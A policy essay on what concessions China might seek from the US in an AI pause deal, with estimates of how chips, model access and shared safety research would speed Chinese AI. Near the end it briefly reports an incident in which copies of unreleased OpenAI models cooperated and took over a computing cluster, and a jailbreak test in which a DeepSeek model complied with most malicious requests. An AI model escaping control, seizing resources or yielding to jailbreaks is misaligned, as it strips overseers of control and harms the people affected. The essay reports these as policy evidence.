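There is little evidence that Beijing would ask for access to American models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and that Amodei refused. The think tank may not have been asking on the government's behalf, though the government would have an obvious reason to want such a model, which could find holes in its own networks. Chinese labs could also distill the model by training their own models on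 its answers.

The companies decide first whom to serve, but the government can overrule them. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users. A lab can therefore cut off access almost at once, but it can't recover answers that a customer has already saved.

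This concession looks politically almost impossible. In September the American government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China calls such accusations groundless. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep model access off the agenda.

Shared safety research is a more likely offer, although analysts usually propose it as a benefit to both countries. China might gain better ways to test models for dangerous abilities and to keep them under control, but it may need less help than many Americans assume. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

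The labs hold most of the useful research, so the government would need their help to share it. Nobody can take research back once it is shared, so Singer would let the two countries compare how they organise their testing, but not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. Some Chinese strategists, in turn, worry that sharing safety data is an American trick to obtain China's secrets.

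### Tariffs and global AI bodies

China has asked for tariff relief in trade talks, but apparently never in connection with AI safety. In Stockholm in July 2025, it tried and failed to get a 20% tariff lifted that Trump had imposed over fentanyl, according to ICAS (2025), a think tank in Washington. Trump halved the tariff that November in return for Chinese action against the drug trade. So Washington has already exchanged tariff relief for Chinese cooperation on a separate security problem.

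Tariff relief would raise Chinese export earnings without giving Chinese labs any chips. The president can grant it within limits set by Congress and the courts, and can usually restore the tariff if China breaks the agreement. But tariffs are already tied to other promises. In September Bessent said that China was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), and other officials complained about rare-earth deliveries. A pause that depended on the same tariffs could collapse because of a dispute over farm goods.

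China openly asks for a larger voice in global AI bodies. It wants the United Nations to lead, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its plan for global governance also calls on the West to share AI technology with poorer countries. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a veiled attack on chip controls, so a larger voice for China could lead to pressure for more chips.

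Beijing would gain status and some influence over the rules. The president could support a UN framework or back China's admission to the network of government AI safety institutes, which excludes it. He has shown no interest, telling the UN General Assembly in September that America rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States could later leave a body it had joined but couldn't easily expel China.

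### Concessions within the pause itself

China could also ask for time to catch up before any limits take effect. Beijing hasn't publicly asked for this in AI, but it has argued in nuclear talks that the countries with the most weapons should cut first, which suggests it might. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock the country into second place.

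The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for that worry. Under it, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that America or Britain could have. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

How much a pause would let China catch up depends on what the limit measures. If both countries agreed not to go beyond the capability of today's best American model, American labs would have to wait for Chinese labs to reach it. American officials estimate that Chinese models are three to eight months behind, so the wait would be about that long if Chinese labs kept up their present pace. An equal limit on total compute would be a much larger concession for the United States. By Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1, it would have to switch off almost 90% of its AI compute to match what China has now. China would presumably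 prefer the compute limit, but no American president is likely to accept it.

The president would negotiate such terms, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Once China had caught up, Washington couldn't undo that and could only try to build a new lead.

Beijing is also expected to ask for reciprocal inspection of American labs. If it admitted foreign inspectors, it would almost certainly want its own, or at least neutral ones, in American data centres. Inspections would give it confidence that the Americans had stopped, and perhaps a look at valuable technology. Washington could later end the inspections, but it couldn't recover what the inspectors had learned. Congress would probably have to give inspectors legal access to private companies, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. Such inspections have a precedent in a 1987 missile treaty, which allowed Soviet inspectors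 to be stationed outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah for years.

| Concession | Evidence of demand | Main gain for Beijing | Who decides in Washington | Can it be taken back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | On record | Compute now | Commerce Department, under the president | Future sales only |
| High-bandwidth memory | On record, in trade talks | Better Chinese-made chips | Commerce Department | Future sales only |
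| Chipmaking equipment | Expected | An independent chip industry | Commerce Department, with allied governments | Barely |
| Cloud access | On record, as a complaint | Rented compute | Commerce Department | Yes, but trained models remain |
| Removal from blacklists | On record, as a complaint | Suppliers and partners | Committee of several departments | Yes, but purchases remain |
| American models | One think tank's request | Cyber-defence, distillation | Labs and Commerce Department | Access yes, saved answers no |
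| Safety research | Expected | Better testing and control | Labs and government | No |
| Tariff relief | On record, in trade talks | Export earnings | President, within legal limits | Yes |
| Voice in global AI bodies | On record | Status, influence over rules | President | Partly |
| Limits that let China catch up | Expected | Parity | President, and the Senate for a treaty | No |
| Inspection of American labs | Expected | Assurance, perhaps secrets | President, Congress and labs | Future visits only |

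Tariff relief is the easiest concession to reverse, and it does little for Chinese AI. Of the concessions that would directly help Chinese labs, cloud access is the one Washington could most fully withdraw if China cheated.

### Has anyone tied Taiwan to an AI deal?

No Chinese official seems to have publicly asked for a concession on Taiwan in return for limits on AI, and McGuire and Singer don't propose one. The Economist article mentions Taiwan only as an agenda item for the May summit and in a warning about climate talks, which China broke off in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited the island.

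There is more evidence that the issue of Taiwan could wreck a deal than that Beijing would ask for concessions on it in return for a pause. Beijing could still ask for some, such as a delay in US arms sales to Taiwan. The president could agree and resume the sales later, but Congress would object loudly, and Taiwan would have lost time that it might need.

### Bargaining ploy or real obstacle?

McGuire believes Beijing uses safety talks to get the technology it needs to catch up. In his view, China won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. He would limit talks with China to safety and tighten the chip controls at the same time.

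Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees. He told The Wire China that China could hardly see the controls as anything but "an act of aggression", and that loosening them in return for a safety agreement "would be a trade worth considering". Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, expects tighter controls to make technical safety talks harder.

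Mallaby supported the controls in 2023. He changed his mind after eight days in China, where he had about 30 conversations on AI and found people raising safety without being asked. He spoke to a small sample of people who wanted to meet a foreign author, and his translator warned him that the Party had little interest in anything except acceleration. Mallaby doesn't want to drop the controls unilaterally, and thinks talks could start while they remain in place.

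The Geneva talks don't show which theory is right, because Chinese delegates would be expected to complain about chips under either one. McGuire also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, but this evidence is ambiguous too. A government that believes this might exploit the talks, but it might also sincerely refuse any pause that left the American advantage in place.

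The 2025 request for memory chips supports McGuire somewhat more. Beijing asked for them as part of a trade deal, when no pause was in prospect, so it would probably want them whether or not it meant to keep a promise on AI. The request therefore reveals little about its sincerity. Its response to a conditional offer, such as cloud access that lasted only as long as inspectors could confirm a pause, would reveal more. If Beijing rejected the inspectors and kept asking for chips, McGuire would look right, although Beijing might also reject inspectors because it feared spying.

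## How much would more chips speed up Chinese AI?

More chips would speed up Chinese AI, but less than proportionally. By a common rule of thumb, a Chinese lab that doubled its compute would do research about 40% faster. Since Washington allowed the sale of H200s to China, far too few have arrived to double a lab's compute, largely because Beijing has kept most of them out. Chipmaking equipment would add less compute than chips at first, but probably much more over a decade.

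### How compute becomes progress

The most familiar use of compute is a larger training run. A model generally improves when its developer uses more calculations to train it, and the number of calculations depends on how many chips the developer has and how long it runs them. Outside estimates of the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, suggest that ten thousand H200s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat its training in about two months. A hundred thousand could do it in six days, or complete a run ten times as large in two months.

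Most of a lab's compute goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Researchers test new methods and data on smaller models before committing to a large training run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers how far advanced AI could speed up their field, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

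Chips also provide some of a lab's research labor, because labs now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and each copy of a model needs compute. But a thousand copies can't do in a day what one does in a thousand days, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a separate constraint on recursive self-improvement, one that eases only as fast as technology increases the amount of work that can usefully be done in parallel.

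Finally, a finished model needs chips to run for customers, companies and the military. The benefit of having more chips for this grows almost in proportion to compute. Parrack reckons that a 9-to-1 advantage lets America run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If America had nine units of compute and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5).

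### What would happen if a Chinese lab doubled its compute?

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Suppose a concession let the Chinese lab double its compute while the American lab's stayed the same. The American lab would then have 1.75 times the Chinese lab's compute. By the same square-root rule, it would do research about 30% faster than the Chinese lab, instead of 90% faster. In a year, the Chinese lab would do the research that takes the American lab about nine months, up from a little over six.

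The 1.9 is a judgement, not a measurement. The limits on parallel research explain why the figure is below 3.5 but not why it is 1.9. A simple model shows where a square root could come from:

speed = (research labour)^0.5 × (compute)^0.5

If the team of human researchers stays the same, only the compute term changes, and speed grows with the square root of compute. Once AI systems do the research, more compute also provides more labour. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies their useful output by only the square root of two, because they duplicate work and wait for each other. The labour term then adds 0.25 to the exponent on compute, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75.

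| Exponent on compute | Speed advantage with 3.5 times the compute | Speed advantage with 1.75 times | Gain to a Chinese lab from doubling its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (a lower guess for human researchers) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 41% |
| 0.75 (AI does the research) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 68% |

The same chips would be more useful to a lab that had automated its research. A government negotiating now should therefore value chips by what they could do in two or three years, when labs may have automated much more of their work.

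All three rows assume that labour and compute can partly replace each other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a more general formula, in which a fixed amount of compute can limit the speed of progress however many AI researchers a lab adds. If that limit is low, a Chinese lab can't make up for missing chips with talent, and extra chips are especially valuable to it. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* estimates how easily one can replace the other from how labs changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. In the paper's basic model, researchers can replace compute fairly easily, but they hardly can once the model allows for experiments that have to grow along with frontier models. We evidently can't yet tell from the data which version is right.

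It seems that a lab can find at least some good ideas with few chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was developed in 2017 using training runs that one H200 could repeat in about a day. DeepSeek has also found ways to save compute. But Epoch AI points out that such methods close the gap between two labs only if they help the lab with less compute more than the other. If both adopt the same method, a lab with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

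Parrack also assumes the two labs have equally capable models. American labs have better models to help with their research, so their real advantage could be larger than 1.9. It could also be smaller, because Chinese labs can learn from what American labs release.

The example also depends on who gets the chips. If a leading American lab holds 15% of American AI compute, Parrack's two ratios imply that its Chinese counterpart holds almost 40% of China's. Beijing could concentrate compute further by giving all the new chips to one company, which would bring that company much closer to the American labs than an even split would.

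### The H200 episode

The best real case is Nvidia's H200, introduced in 2023. It is no longer Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, but Chinese companies still have nothing as good. American controls kept it out of China until December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. He had met Xi in South Korea about six weeks earlier.

A January 2026 rule let Nvidia apply case by case for licences to sell chips to China, and capped those sales at half of its American sales of the same chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips in Taiwan, and the arrangement routed them through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff before they went on to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

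Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to licence records published in November (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms.

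Far fewer chips arrived than were approved. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover both Nvidia and AMD chips, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

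By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities of Nvidia chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported this, citing The Information. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington's licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

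Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $27,000 a chip, a price reported at the start of the year, that would buy roughly 90,000 H200s. This fits the reports that several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

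A November Reuters report is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. The estimate may be too high, or Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips. If the chips are there, Beijing could quickly add them to China's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Washington would therefore have little left to withhold.

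Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than they got. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The small orders Bessent mentioned therefore probably reflect Beijing's limits more than the companies' wishes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally. If each card did a fifth as much useful work as an H200, the order would equal 600,000 H200s, though graphics cards are usually better suited to running models than to training the largest ones.

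The Commerce Department's November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips abroad. It requires a licence for such chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for such chips in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for some American companies. So Beijing has been keeping American chips out of the mainland while Washington restricts the data centres where Chinese companies could use them instead.

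### What could the H200s add?

China's total AI compute isn't public. For a rough sense of scale, suppose it equals that of 3 million H200s, new chips go to all its labs in proportion to the compute they already have, and American compute stays the same. The square-root rule then gives these results.

| Chips added, counted as H200s | Chinese compute | Chinese research speed | Time for what is now a year's research | American lab's speed advantage |
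|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12 months | 1.9 |
| 100,000 (roughly the deliveries so far) | +3% | +2% | 11.8 months | 1.8 |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported limit) | +7% | +3% | 11.6 months | 1.8 |
| 879,000 (American approvals) | +29% | +14% | 10.6 months | 1.6 |
| 3.4 million (requests) | +113% | +46% | 8.2 months | 1.3 |

The chips delivered so far would save Chinese labs about a week of research a year. The approved chips would save about a month and a half if Beijing admitted them all. Only something like the full 3.4 million would produce the large effect in Parrack's example. If China already has the equivalent of 6 million H200s, the first two gains would be about half as large. If one lab received the whole batch, its gain would be much bigger.

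The table treats progress as depending on the amount of compute at a given time, but growth in compute matters too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links this growth to growth in AI's time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the paper's data, the two have grown at nearly the same rate. On this view, one shipment would give China a one-time gain. If Chinese compute doubles every year, 879,000 H200s would give the country the compute it would otherwise have had about four months later. To keep making such gains, it would need ever larger shipments or its own chip factories.

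The paper assumes that compute, rather than research labour, is the bottleneck. Its estimates would no longer hold if AI systems began improving themselves quickly without more chips.

### American and Chinese compute with and without sales

Around the time of Trump's decision in December 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H200). The paper estimates how much AI compute America and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, America would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

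The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia's newest chips calculate much faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Using the 4-bit speed raises the estimate of American compute, but this is fair only to the extent that developers can use such imprecise numbers. The range that assumes chip sales also depends on how many chips China would buy.

These estimates are much more lopsided than Parrack's 9 to 1 because they cover a single year's new chips, whereas he compares all the chips each country has. China's total includes chips it bought legally before the controls tightened, weaker Nvidia models that Washington allowed later, and smuggled chips. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. That estimate also covers a single year, and it implies a ratio of about 50 to 1, near the top of the Institute's range.

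Combining the two kinds of figure shows what sales could do. Say America starts the year with 9 units of compute and China with 1, and America adds another 9 during the year:

- If America adds 21 times as much as China, China gains 0.4 units and the ratio of totals rises to about 13 to 1.
- At 6.7 times, China gains 1.3 units and the ratio falls to about 8 to 1.
- At 1.2 times, China gains 7.5 units and the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

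The third case would transform the competition, but neither government has come close to allowing it. Washington approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, and Beijing let in a fraction of those.

The 9 to 1 ratio is also uncertain. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts the American advantage at roughly 7 to 1.

### Chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

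A shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of compute, which matters less as other compute grows. A batch that adds 29% to China's compute today would add only about 15% once the rest of China's compute had doubled. Chipmaking equipment adds production capacity, so its contribution accumulates as it makes more chips.

Suppose Washington could approve either a single immediate shipment of 879,000 H200s or equipment that let Chinese factories make the equivalent of an extra 200,000 H200s a year, starting in two years. The factories would take almost six and a half years from approval to match the shipment. By then many of the shipped H200s would be worn out or obsolete, but the factories would still be making chips.

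Which concession is more dangerous therefore depends on when the most powerful AI arrives. If the decisive advances come by 2028, the chips would matter far more because new factories would barely have started. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its controls poorly. Strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. The equipment controls might therefore delay China by five years or more, though the industry has surprised forecasters before. The same forecasters expect China to be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only in the 2030s.

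A long pause would make chipmaking equipment more valuable, because it would delay advances in frontier AI while Chinese factories kept improving. A negotiator who thinks mainly about the next two years could refuse to provide chips, offer the equipment instead, and make China much stronger by the time the pause ended.

A shipment of high-bandwidth memory eventually runs out, like a shipment of chips, but it lets Chinese factories finish processors that they couldn't otherwise sell. Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor uses eight stacks of this memory, so a million stacks would be enough for 125,000 processors. Production would rise by that much only if memory is what limits it. If Huawei's suppliers can't make enough of the processors themselves, the extra memory will go unused.

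### Would sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, lobbied for months for the H200 sales. He argued that export controls push China to build its own chip industry and that sales keep Chinese developers using American technology. Each Nvidia chip sold takes revenue from Huawei, and developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. If this is right, selling chips would speed up Chinese AI now but slow it later, and would preserve a supply that Washington could threaten to cut off.

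The H200 episode counts against the second half of the argument. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing rationed them and told companies to use Chinese processors where they could. A government this protective of its chipmakers won't let American sales take their whole market. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency before the 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year.

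The controls may still have made that effort more urgent, and easing them later may not remove the urgency. Beijing has learned that an American president can cut off its chips, and that the next decision could tighten or ease the controls. If Washington can easily withdraw a concession, it has more leverage over China, but Beijing also has a good reason to keep building chip factories.

Anthropic worries about the opposite. In the less favourable of its scenarios for 2028, Washington leaves loopholes in its controls open, and Chinese companies use the compute they obtain to catch up. The H200 deliveries have been too small to test this either.

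Beijing's reluctance also makes finished chips a doubtful bargaining tool. If it doesn't want many of them, Washington gives up little by offering them but won't get much restraint in return. The companies do want them, though, and Beijing could change its mind if Chinese processors fell further behind. It might also accept a limited number for training while keeping the rest of the market for Huawei, which is roughly the split Chinese officials had in mind in July. American chips would then be used for training, the activity a pause is meant to limit.

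### What would the chips do during a pause?

A pause that held would remove much of the chips' value for frontier research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a lab that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. They propose shifting compute from research to customers, which in their example cuts the research share to 19% and raises the customer share to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A full pause would go further than their pacing proposal.

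Under such a rule, extra chips would mostly let Chinese companies run more copies of existing models. That would help the economy, but also the armed forces and hackers. Doubling China's compute would cut America's ninefold advantage in deployed AI to 4.5-fold, even if neither country trained anything new.

Chinese labs could also use the chips to catch up with the best American models without breaking the agreement. If a Chinese lab needed six months to catch up, doubling its compute would cut that to a little over four months under the square-root rule.

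China would still have the chips it bought during a pause when the pause ended. With several years' worth, it could start large training runs on the first day, so the terms for ending the pause would matter as much as the number of chips sold during it. If the pause didn't hold, China could also use the chips for a secret project, so their value to Beijing depends heavily on what inspectors can see.

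## How much would access to American models and research speed up Chinese AI?

Legal access to American models would probably speed up Chinese AI less than a large shipment of chips would, partly because Chinese labs already have access to those models through resellers. Nobody has measured how much they gain that way. Most safety research would help them even less. The main exception is research on training methods, because the methods that make a model safer often make it more useful too.

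### How a stronger model helps a follower

The best-known way is distillation, which uses a stronger model's outputs to train another model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it is attractive because a lab can reuse the result of one expensive query repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A lab can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

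The stronger model can also work as a research assistant. IFP (the Institute for Progress) describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But Chinese labs already have capable assistants, so they would gain only the difference between those and the American ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and IFP reports that the length of programming task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. These figures suggest that an American assistant can handle tasks about twice as long as a Chinese one can. It is unclear how much that speeds up research, since Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026, even at the American labs.

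Finally, a new model gives competitors a target to copy. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several labs followed within months. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for the training run alone.

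SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models match the first closed model of each AI generation in half the time it took in the previous generation. Epoch AI finds that the lag behind the newest closed model is roughly constant. Both can be true because closed labs keep releasing better models while open models catch up to earlier ones.

### The accusations and the replies

The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers.

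| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the account data, and Anthropic competes with all three labs.

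None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese embassy called a broader White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials, speaking privately at a meeting in Chengdu in July, defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

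The dispute became more specific that month, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very capable open-weight model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻), Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record.

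Xia's count leaves out a few days in June when Fable was first on sale. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a lab could collect a lot of data in that time. Even so, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, thinks the timing means that Fable probably had no effect on K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also said the accusation lacked evidence.

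Moonshot may well have used older Claude models. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that its K3 model called itself Claude 15% of the time. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that models pick up this habit when they learn to predict Claude's text. The habit doesn't show how much K3 gained from that text.

### How much does distillation help?

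Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thinks that much text from Claude could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but doubts that it was crucial. He expects DeepSeek's much smaller dataset to have had a negligible effect.

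The clearest measurements of distillation come from a case that involved no American model. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own model, R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 62.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this and similar cases that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

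If distillation cut a Chinese lab's total need for compute to a third, that would be worth as much as tripling the lab's chips, and by the square-root rule it would raise research speed by about 73%. The real gain is probably much smaller, because labs spend most of their compute on experiments, which distillation doesn't replace. The gain also shrinks as the Chinese models approach the capability of the American models they are distilled from.

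Distillation may also be losing importance. Labs now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. The model has to generate its own attempts during this training, so a Chinese lab needs its own chips. Distilled answers still help at the start. Beren considers them a very good starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, 2026).

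An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In September, the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and listed the models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but the number of queries doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

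Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, thinks K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs advance only by learning from American models. The Information reports that K3 beat Fable on Arena's coding leaderboard. But a model can outperform the one it learned from. Lambert thinks this happened at Anthropic, when a mid-sized Claude model that had learned from a larger one became the company's best.

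*America First*, by mtslive, suggests measuring what share of a foreign model's ability comes from American models. It argues that the share is large, but describes that argument as speculation. Until someone measures the share, the official's "main reason" is a guess. Distillation probably saves Chinese labs some months on particular skills, especially new ones where American models are far ahead.

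### What would legal access add?

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and both it and OpenAI restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. Chinese labs get around these restrictions through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Lifting the restrictions as a concession would save the labs the cost and risk of evasion and give them a steadier supply of answers, which is worth much less than going from no access to full access.

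Washington might try to allow ordinary use and forbid distillation, but the two are hard to tell apart by volume. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while a company with 10,000 programmers who each used a million tokens a day would use 10 billion a day. Anthropic instead looks for thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one skill, but a patient lab could learn to vary its requests.

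The concession would help some Chinese labs more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts a larger effect. It says America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, but doesn't separate the two effects.

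During a pause, access to existing models could help Chinese labs reach the agreed limit sooner, but it would do little to help them exceed it. Access to stronger models that American labs had built but not released would be a much bigger concession.

### Which safety research also makes models better?

Safety research ranges from accident reports, which are almost no help to a competitor trying to build a better model, to training methods that can improve a product very quickly.

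| Kind of knowledge | Effect on capability | Cheap to share | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Almost none | What happened and which safeguard failed | Working attack code |
| Security practice | Almost none | General standards | Details of a lab's own defences |
| Test methods | Small to moderate | Procedures and scores | Dangerous questions, automatic graders for difficult tasks |
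| Interpretability tools | Small so far | Published methods | Internal tools for fixing training runs |
| Instruction training | Large | Published methods | Current recipes and data |

OpenAI's July escape is an example of an incident worth reporting. Several copies of unreleased models worked together and also took over one of the company's computing clusters. A Chinese lab could check its own test environment for the same weakness without learning how OpenAI had trained the models.

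Labs can make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives the lab time to notice. Sharing this advice with Chinese labs wouldn't improve their models, but it could make the labs harder for American intelligence agencies to watch. During a pause, that might matter more than a small gain in capability.

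Tests are less straightforward. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A Chinese lab could use the same test to find and fix the problem. But a lab can also use any automatically graded test to train a model, by rewarding it for correct answers. Training on a refusal test is harmless, but training on a hard programming test could make the model better at programming.

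Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Researchers can use the same method to look for patterns linked to deception. The method could also help engineers learn why a model fails at a task, but so far labs seem to have gained far more from additional training.

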